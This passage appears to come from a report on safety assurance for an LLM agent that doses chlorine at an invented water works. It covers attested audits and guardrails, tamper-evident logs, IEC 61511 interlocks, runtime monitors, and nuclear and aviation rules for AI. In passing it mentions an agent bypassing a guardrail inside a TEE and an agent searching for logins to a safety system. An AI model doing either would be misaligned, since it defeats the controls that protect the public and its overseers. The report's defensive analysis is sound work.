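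Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde forged AMD attestations using software alone, and Tom's Hardware reports that the method worked every time. Because the measurements also cover firmware, a verifier can respond to some flaws by refusing machines that still run faulty firmware, but only after someone has discovered the flaw.

Attestation may also fail to show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The dosing controller could then check a trustworthy server while taking its commands from a compromised one. A dedicated cable between the controller and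 the trustworthy server would make this attack much harder.

These attacks take far more skill than editing a text file, so attestation still makes cheating harder. But an operator who relies on it should also show who can open the server and how anyone would notice if someone did.

### Attested audits

Some researchers use the same hardware to prove facts about AI systems. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model when the vendor will not hand it over and the auditor will not hand over the test questions, because the vendor could use them to cheat. Both sides send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Anyone who uses the model later can get a signed statement that a particular reply came from the model with that score.

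This would help if the vendor replaced the model after testing. If an auditor had tested the agent in 3,000 simulated storms this way, the works could refuse any model whose hash did not match that of the tested model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after a crash, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving it had passed a proper audit. A similar proof for the agent would not show that the simulated storms resembled real ones.

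Their prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model at 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The prototype might still be fast enough for the dosing agent, which has about seven minutes for each decision. A decision that takes 300 tokens would need nearly three minutes. Running 3,000 storms of 200 decisions each would take one machine about three years, but 30 machines could finish in under six weeks for roughly $10,000. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in TEEs to reduce the extra cost considerably.

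A regulator should check that the tested model and the deployed one are the same. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed model because the TEE had limited memory. Their design allows a vendor to deploy the full model with a signed proof that the compressed one was made from it. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the full model scored 58.9%, though differences in the setup may explain part of the gap. Models that score differently on such a test could also choose different doses during a storm.

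Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But a single broken TEE would then be enough to leak the model or the questions.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a related "Trust Certificate" that ties an agent's version to its results in simulated scenarios. In the pilot, the scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, so even a genuine certificate based on them could leave about half the requirements untested.

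### Attested guardrails

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to agents while they run. A guardrail is a check on an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, such as the model-based filter at the works. People who use an agent over the internet normally have to trust the developer's claim that the guardrail is there.

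In this design, the developer loads a public guardrail into a TEE, and the TEE measures it. The developer then loads the private agent behind the guardrail. Each reply can come with a signed statement that includes a hash of the user's message and the reply. Jin and colleagues made 210 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, the statement or the reply, and the verification caught every one. Running inside the TEE made responses about a third slower on average, which would not matter at a plant that sends a request every seven minutes.

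The researchers warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test data. A developer could therefore prove that the guardrail had checked a dangerous reply, even though it had missed the danger. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail to find out what it misses.

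The TEE does not measure the agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the TEE may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only written instructions that cannot run as a program. Their agent also relied on language models run by outside companies, and they leave the verifier to decide whether to trust those models.

This method would be more useful to the works than to most users of chatbots, because the works' policy engine is deterministic. Proof that the engine checked a request for 3.01 mg/l, together with the analysis of its rules, is strong evidence that the engine refused the request.

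### What regulators can use logs for

After an accident, investigators need to know the order of events: when the river changed, what the sensors showed, and what the agent requested and when. A tamper-evident log is especially useful here because the operator may have a motive to edit it.

Logs also have to be kept until somebody asks for them. TechRadar reports that organisations typically keep such logs for only 90 days, and it lists AI incidents in which detection, notification or confirmation took 72 days, 84 days and about four months.

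The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor its performance. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation using the system (here, the works). Other laws can change the period.

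Six months is longer than any delay in TechRadar's list, but at 12 storms a year it covers only about six storms. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a dosing agent's provider has to decide what to record. None of the three articles explicitly requires the log to be tamper-evident.

Logs can also show that a control operated over a period. An auditor who wants to know whether the policy engine checked every request from January to June, about 36,000 in all, can rerun them through the same version of the rules. The hash chain shows that nobody edited the entries, repeated attestations support the claim that the version stayed the same, and the controller's log shows whether any commands arrived by another route. Together these are strong evidence that the control worked as designed for six months, which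 a one-day test could not show.

Finally, logs record operating experience that can support later claims about reliability. Leaving out a single failure can make the agent look much more reliable than it does in the full record. If the works sends its log codes to the regulator every night, the vendor cannot later remove a bad storm from the record without being detected. The works would have to keep the logs for years instead of months.

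Aviation has long experience with this kind of evidence. US rules require airliners to carry a flight data recorder that keeps at least the last 25 hours of data. The data come from the aircraft's sensors and systems, so they do not depend on what the crew remember or choose to report. Searchers took nearly two years to recover the recorders from Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The data included false airspeed readings, because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. The recorder had stored these readings as it received them, and they helped investigators work out what had happened.

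A regulator could sensibly require the works to keep a tamper-evident log as a condition of using the agent, but the log would not help keep the chlorine residual above 0.2 mg/l during a storm. The regulator would need separate evidence that the agent can do that. Similarly, a good flight recorder is not enough to certify a new type of aircraft. Before it carries passengers, its manufacturer has to show through tests and analysis that the structure, engines and controls meet the airworthiness rules.

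## Can an independent safety system carry the safety claim?

Refineries and chemical plants have relied on complicated control systems for decades, although nobody has proved that they never make a dangerous mistake. Their engineers assume the controller will sometimes fail, so they put a separate, much simpler safeguard beside it and certify only the safeguard. If the same arrangement works for an AI agent, the operator does not have to show how often the agent is right.

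The invented works already has a safeguard of this kind, the hardwired interlock that cuts power to the dosing pump when chlorine rises above 3.5 mg/l. The operator still has to show that the interlock is reliable enough. The reliability required depends partly on how often the agent triggers it.

### From a hazard to a required reliability

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out the method. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in all industries, and makers of safety equipment are its main users. IEC 61511 adapts it for plants that process chemicals, oil, gas and similar materials. Workplace safety regulators in Britain and the US recognise IEC 61511 or its American version as good engineering practice, though neither IEC standard is a law.

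The main part of IEC 61511, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), starts from an analysis of hazards. At the works, it would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the hazardous events and their causes. Too much chlorine could come from a bad setpoint, a jammed pump or a false sensor reading.
2. They estimate how often each event would happen without a safeguard, and how much harm it would do.
3. They compare that with how often the operator and the regulator are willing to let it happen.
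4. They assign the missing risk reduction to particular safeguards.

The result is a list of safety functions, which are actions that bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, when a specified hazard arises. The interlock's safety function is to cut power to the dosing pump when chlorine exceeds 3.5 mg/l. A sensor, a relay and a power switch must all work for this to happen.

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety function does not work when needed. Suppose high chlorine would occur once every five years without the interlock, and the regulator will accept it once every 1,000 years. The interlock's PFD can then be at most 1 in 200. Both standards group these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that must act often or continuously, they use failures per hour instead of PFD.

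| Level | Chance of failure when called upon | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

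An interlock that may fail 1 time in 200 has to meet SIL 2.

If the instruments would have to reduce a risk by a factor of more than 10,000, IEC 61511 tells engineers to reconsider the plant itself, because such reliability is hard to reach and maintain. They might remove the hazard at its source or keep less of the dangerous material on site. The works could fit a smaller dosing pump that adds at most 3.5 mg/l at normal flow. No software could raise the pump's maximum output, but the agent could still increase the concentration by slowing the water. At half the normal flow, the same pump could add 7 mg/l.

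### The rules that come with the numbers

Engineers can calculate a PFD for a relay because relays wear out at fairly steady rates, and manufacturers have records on thousands of them. A mistake in a design or a program causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and nobody can look up its rate in a table. IEC concedes that many such causes can only be assessed qualitatively.

Each SIL therefore comes with rules for specifying, building, checking and changing the safety function. IEC 61511 requires a written specification that defines the safe state, the reading at which the function acts, how quickly it must respond and how many false alarms are tolerable. Unless the specification makes an exception, the equipment must stay in the safe state until somebody resets it, and there must be a manual stop that works independently of the safety system's logic. If anything changes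 during testing, engineers must analyse which parts the change affects and what they need to check again. Staff must also test the finished function regularly, because an interlock can be broken for months without anyone noticing.

IEC 61508 grades software development techniques by SIL. It highly recommends formal methods, such as the mathematical proofs behind Cedar, at SIL 4. It recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

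An LLM agent fits these rules badly because its makers cannot specify in advance what it should do in every situation, and nobody can work out which behaviours a new model version will affect. The interlock, by contrast, has one input, one threshold and one output, so an engineer can check all of it in an afternoon.

### What makes a safeguard independent?

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works regardless of the state of the controller and the other safeguards. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who sits on the American committee for these standards, lists seven conditions a safeguard must meet to qualify. The third row of the table combines the two conditions that concern reliability.

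| Condition | For the chlorine interlock |
|---|---|
| It is designed for the specific hazard | It acts on high chlorine and does nothing else |
| It is independent of the cause and of other safeguards | It has its own sensor and cuts the power itself, without using the PLC |
| It works when needed | Failure data and regular tests support the figure claimed for it |
| People can audit and test it | An inspector can feed it a false reading and watch the pump stop |
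| It is secure | Nobody can change the 3.5 mg/l threshold over the network |
| People control changes to it | An engineer reviews any new sensor or threshold beforehand |

Marszal calls independence the hardest of these to establish for anything in the control system. A backup controller that runs alongside the main one does not count as independent under IEC 61511, because the two share parts and software. By the same reasoning, a second copy of the agent would not count either.

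Separate equipment can still fail for a shared reason. The interlock's sensor and the controller's sensor sit in the same water, so dirt could foul both. If one technician calibrates both on the same morning with the same faulty test solution, both will read low. The IEC asks engineers to look for shared maintenance and testing. The works could use two different types of sensor and have different people calibrate them on different days.

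### How the agent changes what the interlock must achieve

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's 73,000 requests a year would push the chlorine above 3.5 mg/l if it took effect. That makes 73 hazardous requests a year. The vendor claims that the filter, the policy engine and the wrapper together stop 99% of them, and that the rest get through because of false readings or mistakes in the rules. The interlock would then have to act 0.73 times a year, or about once every 16 months.

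An assessor who follows IEC 61511 would not accept the 99%, because clause 9.3.2 limits the risk reduction claimed for a safeguard in the ordinary control system to a factor of 10. Clause 9.3.3 allows more only if the equipment is designed and managed to the standard. According to Marszal, most plants' own procedures have used the same limit since the early 1990s. With a factor of 10, the interlock faces 7.3 demands a year.

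The vendor also can't claim a factor of 10 for each of the three pieces of software. When the control system causes the hazardous event, clause 9.3.4 allows only one safeguard within that system to count. An assessor would probably treat the agent as part of the control system, since it helps run the plant and is not part of the safety system. The filter would be a poor choice for that safeguard because it may share the agent's weaknesses. The policy engine is a better candidate if it runs on its own machine and reads its own sensors.

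IEC does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At 73 hazardous requests a year, the agent is more than 800 times worse than that. A vendor could argue that its agent is much better than 1 in 1,000, but even a perfect test record would not let it claim a rate below once in 11 years unless it built the agent to the standard.

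More than one demand a year also changes how engineers judge the interlock. IEC 61508 then uses the hourly failure rate instead of the PFD. IEC 61511 formally allows either for a function that acts on demand, but the PFD gives a misleading answer here. Suppose the interlock breaks λ times a year on average, and nobody notices until the annual test. It has then been broken for half a year on average, so

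PFD ≈ λ/2

With 7.3 demands a year, multiplying gives 7.3 × λ/2, or about 3.7λ accidents a year, which is nearly four accidents for every breakdown. In practice, the first accident would reveal that the interlock was broken, and somebody would repair it. Accidents therefore can't happen more often than breakdowns, and when demands are frequent, the breakdown rate is the relevant measure.

Suppose the regulator accepts excess chlorine once every 1,000 years. The table compares what the interlock would have to achieve with and without the agent.

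| Arrangement | Demands a year | Interlock requirement | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, no agent | 0.09 | Fails at most 1 time in 88 | SIL 1 |
| Agent, with the vendor's 99% | 0.73 | Fails at most 1 time in 730 | SIL 2 |
| Agent, with a factor of 10 | 7.3 | Breaks at most once in 1,000 years | SIL 2, by hourly rate |
| Agent, with no credit for software | 73 | Breaks at most once in 1,000 years | SIL 2, by hourly rate |

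An interlock that is tested every year and breaks once every 44 years is good enough without the agent, but it must be more than 20 times as reliable with the agent. IEC 61511 also normally requires a SIL 2 function to keep working after any one part fails if demands on it are frequent, but not if they are rare. The works would therefore probably have to add a second sensor, relay and power switch. The interlock's old certificate would no longer be enough once the agent was added, even though the interlock itself had not changed.

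The last two rows have the same requirement, so once the interlock meets it, the safety calculation no longer depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the vendor installs a worse model that makes ten times as many hazardous requests, customers are still protected from excess chlorine, although the dosing stops far more often. Measured success rates cannot give the operator this assurance. By the 3/n rule, showing that one interlock meets the requirement through testing alone would take 3,000 years without a breakdown, but engineers can calculate its failure rate from records of the same relays and switches in many other plants.

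### Therac-25 and Triton

In the 1980s, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25. It could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to make X-rays. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that stopped the strong beam from firing when the target was out of place. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died.

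Leveson and Turner investigated the Therac-25 accidents in a 1993 paper. In two of them, the operator quickly corrected a typing mistake, and the software did not register the correction properly. The older Therac-20 had the same programming error, but there it only blew fuses, because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer choosing the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

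AECL took years of safe operation as evidence that its software was safe, when the interlocks had been hiding the software's faults. The operator of the works could make the same mistake after a year without bad water, crediting the policy engine and removing the interlock to save on maintenance. The record of how often the interlock acted would show whether the policy engine had kept the water safe on its own.

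In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders could reach both the main controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and its separate safety controllers. They broke into the plant's network and took over a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. These controllers have a key switch that can block new programs, but someone had left it set to allow them. The intruders installed malware that could rewrite the controllers' memory. According to the security company FireEye, which investigated, the intruders apparently triggered a shutdown of the plant by accident when the controllers detected an inconsistency. Otherwise the plant might have kept running with safeguards that looked normal but no longer worked.

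IEC 61511 began requiring a security assessment of safety systems in 2016, the year before the attack. A hardwired interlock is a much smaller target because it has no program to rewrite and no network connection. But many plants use programmable safety controllers, which can handle hundreds of safety functions. At such a plant, an agent that searches for logins, as the one at PocketOS did, must not be able to find one for the safety system. The surest protection is to leave no connection between the two networks and take the key out of the switch.

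### Monitors that take over instead of stopping

At 7.3 demands a year, the interlock would stop the dosing about every seven weeks, and each stop would leave customers with too little chlorine. The works therefore needs a safeguard that can keep dosing.

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A simple, verified monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simpler one when the equipment nears a safety limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The complex controller normally runs the equipment, while the monitor keeps checking whether the simple controller could still recover from the present state and switches to it before recovery becomes impossible. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has an advanced flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's.

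ASTM F3269, an aircraft standard, describes a similar design with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a "complex function". The complex function may be too complicated to meet the usual aircraft software rules, as long as the parts that limit it are dependable.

Shielding applies the idea of an independent safety system to AI that learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues use a model of the AI's surroundings to calculate in advance which actions leave a safe way forward. The shield blocks or replaces all the others. One of their examples is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The mathematical guarantee of safety holds for a real tank only if the tank behaves as the model assumes.

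At the works, the simple controller could be a backup pump that adjusts to the flow so that the water always receives 2.5 mg/l of chlorine. If the river water uses up between 0.8 and 2.0 mg/l, as in the earlier example, this leaves a residual between 0.5 and 1.7 mg/l. Starting the backup and disconnecting the agent's pump would then be safe whether the chlorine was too high or too low.

Deciding when to switch to the backup is harder. Suppose water takes 20 minutes to flow from the dosing point to the chlorine sensor, and the amount of chlorine the river water consumes can rise by at most 0.01 mg/l per minute. When the backup starts, the water already in the pipe could have a chlorine residual 0.2 mg/l lower than the sensor shows. The agent may also have cut the dose during those 20 minutes. If the policy engine allows one 5% cut every seven minutes, three cuts would lower the dose from 1.50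 to 1.29 mg/l, a further drop of 0.21 mg/l.

0.20 + 0.20 + 0.21 = 0.61

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at 0.61 mg/l to keep the residual above the legal minimum of 0.20 mg/l. The 0.4 mg/l threshold suggested earlier is too low. But the residual is only 0.70 mg/l on a calm day, so fairly small changes in the river would trigger the backup, and the agent would spend much of its time disconnected.

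The works could let the agent cut the dose only once an hour, which would lower the threshold to about 0.48 mg/l. The monitor's calculation would then rely on the policy engine to enforce that rule, so the engine would become part of the safety function and have to meet the same standard as the monitor. An operator can do this if the engine has only a few short rules, but can then no longer treat it as ordinary software. Raising the normal dose would also give the agent more room, but would use more chlorine.

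CISA and its partners recommend much the same approach in their December 2025 guidance. They want critical operations to continue without disruption when an AI system fails, and they ask operators to extend their existing functional safety processes to cover how the system can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

### What standards say about AI near a safety function

In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has the same text. The report gives information and examples but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some forbid it.

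The report sorts AI by how close it is to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | It runs inside the safety-related system |
| B | Engineers use it to develop that system |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | It is outside, and separation and control of its behaviour prevent any effect |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs methods beyond those standards, and such methods exist. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III. An LLM that reads free text and chooses its own actions probably belongs in Class III.

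According to the report, there is no known adequate approach for Class III at levels A, B or C. At level D, engineers can use existing functional safety methods for any class.

The classification therefore decides whether the works has a recognised way forward. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, as the dosing agent does. The operator could argue for level D if the interlock meets its hourly failure rate, because the interlock's reliability then no longer depends on the number of demands. An assessor might still disagree, because the agent affects how often the equipment acts and how quickly it wears.

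If the works relies on the agent to raise the dose in a storm, the agent is performing a safety function and belongs at level A. The operator can claim a better level only once the backup pump and its monitor have taken over that job.

TR 5469, which also discusses such monitors and limits, warns that simple limits on an AI system's output can be so restrictive that the system ends up imitating the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. Fixed limits are also usually unsuitable where the process responds slowly, as chlorine levels in a long pipe do. TR 5469 suggests calculating a region of operating states that the process can't leave under the simple controller, but says that such regions are typically conservative.

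ISO and IEC are working on a successor, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the first part as a project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. This part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The works' interlock is a non-AI safety function. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A vendor that claims to comply with TS 22440 today is complying with a draft, and a committee draft can still change considerably.

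### Needless trips

A safeguard can also cause harm by acting when nothing is wrong. On 14 August 2003, a protective relay in Ohio disconnected a major power line because it treated a heavy load as a fault. Losing that line set off a cascade of failures that cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada.

Making an interlock more reliable can also cause more false stops. Suppose one sensor gives a false high reading once every five years. If the works adds a second sensor and lets either one stop the pump, false stops will happen about every two and a half years. If both sensors have to agree, false stops become rare, but a single dead sensor disables the interlock. Many plants use three sensors and act when any two agree, which protects fairly well against both problems but costs more.

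Staff may also switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting their work. IEC 61511 requires written procedures for any such bypass. An inspector should ask to see how often and for how long staff have bypassed the interlock, because it provides no protection while bypassed.

Marszal describes how some refineries avoid costly furnace shutdowns. If the flow of liquid through a furnace's tubes drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the safety system cuts off the fuel, and restarting takes a long time. Since the tubes can often survive for many minutes, some operators delay the shutdown and let the ordinary control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. If the flow returns, the furnace doesn't have to stop. The control system is credited with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, and the full shutdown remains as a backup. The works' backup pump could serve a similar purpose,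 with a complete stop of the water supply as the last resort.

Some services cannot be stopped safely. A water works that shuts down for long enough loses pressure in its pipes, which can let contaminated groundwater in and leave fire crews without water. The operator then has to certify something that keeps running, such as a backup pump, which is harder than certifying a switch that turns something off. If the power fails, an ordinary interlock is still safe because the dosing pump stops, but the backup pump would stop too unless it had its own power supply.

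### Hazards that no sensor can detect in time

An interlock needs something to measure and a limit beyond which the measurement means danger. Chlorine provides both. The chlorine is there to kill parasites and viruses, but the works has no instrument that detects them as the water flows past, and even routine tests for bacteria take about a day. The works relies instead on the known relationship between chlorine, time and disinfection.

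Some harm also builds up too slowly for a trip to catch. Chlorine reacts with natural matter in the water to form by-products, some of which may cause cancer. The US limits for the main by-products apply to annual averages, so an agent that doses slightly too much chlorine all year could break them without reaching 3.5 mg/l. A monthly laboratory report is a better safeguard against this than an interlock.

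Stricter decision rules do not help if nothing detects the hazard. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tested a rule for AI coding agents that blocks an action if any mandatory check fails. Another company's AI model wrote test cases without seeing the checks, and the rule let through 35 of the 79 faults because no check covered those 35. These were artificial software tasks, so the proportion is weak evidence about a waterworks, but a real plant can also have hazards that its engineers forgot to list.

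The method suits the dosing agent because the agent controls two physical quantities, and engineers have long known what makes them dangerous. The method offers much less for an agent that decides which pipe to repair first, drafts warnings to the public or tells staff which alarms to ignore. A bad decision by such an agent can hurt people weeks later, and no sensor reading shows when it becomes dangerous. A regulator who wants to allow such an agent has to judge the AI itself.

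## What do nuclear and aviation regulators accept from systems that learn?

Nuclear and aviation regulators had long assessed complex software before they were asked to assess AI. They now have to decide whether to accept learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of instructions a programmer wrote. Neither sector has finished its rules for these systems, and the drafts suit a small network with one fixed job much better than an agent built on an LLM.

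### Two demands on reactor software

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when its temperature, pressure or another measurement leaves the safe range. If the system depends on software, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the plant's operator to show both production excellence and independent confidence-building.

Production excellence means the supplier worked to a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to the finished system. The supplier has to follow current standards, manage quality well and test every function. Independent confidence-building means a team from outside the supplier examines the finished product. It analyses the final code, checks how the supplier produced it and judges whether the supplier's tests were good enough, preferably using different methods from the supplier's.

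ONR asks for both because careful engineers still make mistakes, and an outside team finds only the mistakes that its methods can detect. If the production evidence has a gap, the operator has to compensate with work aimed at that gap. For example, if the supplier kept poor records of its tests on one module, the operator could test that module again.

British nuclear operators treat bought-in instruments in much the same way. A modern pressure sensor, for example, contains a small program that its maker may have written for oil refineries. The operators ask the maker a standard set of questions about how it developed the program, then run their own checks.

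The vendor of the dosing agent would struggle to answer such questions. It probably bought the LLM from another company, and nobody specified how that model should respond to a muddy river. An outside team could test the agent, but those tests would have to replace most of the production evidence rather than fill one gap in it.

Nuclear regulators and technical advisers from several countries, mostly in Europe, have also agreed a common position on licensing safety-critical software. They ask for evidence about the development process, the product and the competence of the staff. They advise extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. This advice covers conventional programs, which engineers can read line by line. A vendor who claims that an agent fails less often than that is claiming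 more than these regulators readily accept for even the best conventional software.

### Testing the protection system at Sizewell B

The British approach grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk that started generating in 1995. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code. The operator, Nuclear Electric, brought in outside specialists to analyse the code mathematically. Engineers also compared the machine code in the finished system with the source code, because the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can introduce errors.

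Nuclear Electric first aimed for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 demands but later decided that 1 in 1,000 was enough. It could relax the target because Sizewell B also has a secondary protection system, which uses hardwired magnetic logic instead of software and covers the more frequent faults.

A claim of 1 in 1,000 is within reach of statistical testing. Testers pick simulated emergencies at random, in roughly the proportions that engineers expect at the real plant, and feed the matching sensor readings to a copy of the system. Each emergency counts as one demand. The 3/n rule gives 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the equation becomes

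(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01

and n is about 4.6/p. A claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 46,000.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so testers could also apply it to a trained network. But the engineers at Sizewell B were testing fixed code that read a known set of sensors, and physicists had already studied the accidents it had to stop. The engineers could also calculate separately when the system should shut the reactor down. Testers could have most of these advantages with a small network that reads only a few sensors, but not with an agent that also reads maintenance notes, because nobody knows which notes it will receive or how often. Even at Sizewell B, the tests were only part of the evidence, alongside the analysis of the code.

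### What three nuclear regulators say about AI

ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They say the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, and warn that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still want to assess it themselves.

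The regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI decides without human involvement. The right-hand column of this table gives invented examples from a waterworks.

| Region | Effect of a failure on safety | Who decides | At a water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal or none | A person, with help from the AI | The AI suggests an order for routine repairs |
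| 2 | Minimal or none | The AI, with little or no intervention | The AI schedules meter readings |
| 3 | Could be significant | A person, who can check the output first | The AI proposes a new interlock threshold |
| 4 | Could be significant | The AI, with little time for anyone to check | The AI sets the chlorine dose |

In region three, the regulators want a robust process for verifying outputs, because a hidden error could matter a great deal. In region four, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the effects when it doesn't. They add that for some uses, failure may be so serious that the operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

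The boundary between the low and high regions is easy to misjudge. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses a nuclear plant's turbine maintenance records and recommends skipping some of the work. Less maintenance could make the turbine stop more often. A stopped turbine releases no radiation, but each stop can force the reactor to shut down, which puts extra demands on its protection system. The dosing agent puts extra demands on the chlorine interlock in the same way.

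The regulators write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They also doubt that testing alone could provide significant assurance that an AI system is safe. The first claim is probably too strong for a small network with fixed weights and a few sensors, because testers could run it through 4,600 simulated demands as they would any other program. It is much more convincing for an agent that reads free text. In either case, an operator who followed the paper would not assign the AI a failure probability in the safety calculation.

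Instead, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest getting reliability from the design around the AI. Conventional equipment can restrict the AI's outputs, and if every output in the permitted range is safe, the AI's mistakes matter much less. The rule that keeps the dose between 2.2 and 3.0 mg/l works this way. The regulators also want independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on one element. They want the simplest technology that will do the job, so a utility should expect to be asked why it needs AI at all.

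The regulators accept that the risk of using an AI system can be worth taking if the benefit clearly outweighs it. For example, workers often handle radioactive material through gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed box. An AI system doing this work might damage the box, but the workers would receive less radiation. An operator who wanted to use this argument for the dosing agent would have to show that customers get safer water, because lower staff costs would not count as a safety benefit.

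The regulators are cautious about relying on people as the backup. Reactor operators can memorise their plant's logic circuits and notice when one malfunctions, but they can't do this with an AI system when they can see little of how it reaches its outputs. If the system is usually right, they may stop checking it, which would make the human check in region three much weaker than it appears.

Evidence that a system is safe in one place may not hold in another. The regulators describe a vision system that watches for fire in an auxiliary building. If a plant wanted to reuse the system in a room full of safety equipment, the plant would need new evidence because the conditions there are different. Similarly, a vendor who tested an AI dosing agent on lake water would have to test it again on river water.

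### Nuclear work since the 2024 paper

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to find out whether they could accommodate AI. In October 2024 it reported that they were generally sufficient, though some areas could use clarification. This means that the existing rules leave room for AI, but it does not amount to approval of any particular system. An applicant still has to find a way to prove that its system is safe enough.

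The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on software that analyses written language. In the American part of the project, the software sorts reports of events at nuclear plants, and experts make the final judgement. This work may lead to a useful method for evaluating such software, but misfiling a report is less serious than wrongly moving a valve, which a faulty control system could do.

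ONR and England's Environment Agency have tried out AI proposals in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies discuss possible uses before anyone applies for permission. This helps companies find out early which evidence they lack, but the regulators don't approve anything in the sandbox.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a technical report in September 2025, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. It covers nuclear plants from design to decommissioning and includes LLMs among recent developments. The IAEA says that gaps remain to be closed before AI can move from research to operation in nuclear facilities. It also says that the report does not represent a consensus of its member states, and that any use of AI must stay within existing IAEA safety standards. A national regulator can therefore use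 the report as background but cannot treat it as an agreed international test.

Some nuclear plants already use LLMs for office work. In 2024, the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant announced a system that helps staff search the plant's technical documents. If the search misses a page, staff may still notice before anyone touches the equipment.

### How aviation approves ordinary software

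Aviation regulators look more closely at how a developer built the software. The main standard is DO-178C. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. Regulators in the US and Europe accept it as a way of showing that aircraft software meets their rules.

Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. The severity of that outcome determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer has to meet.

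| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
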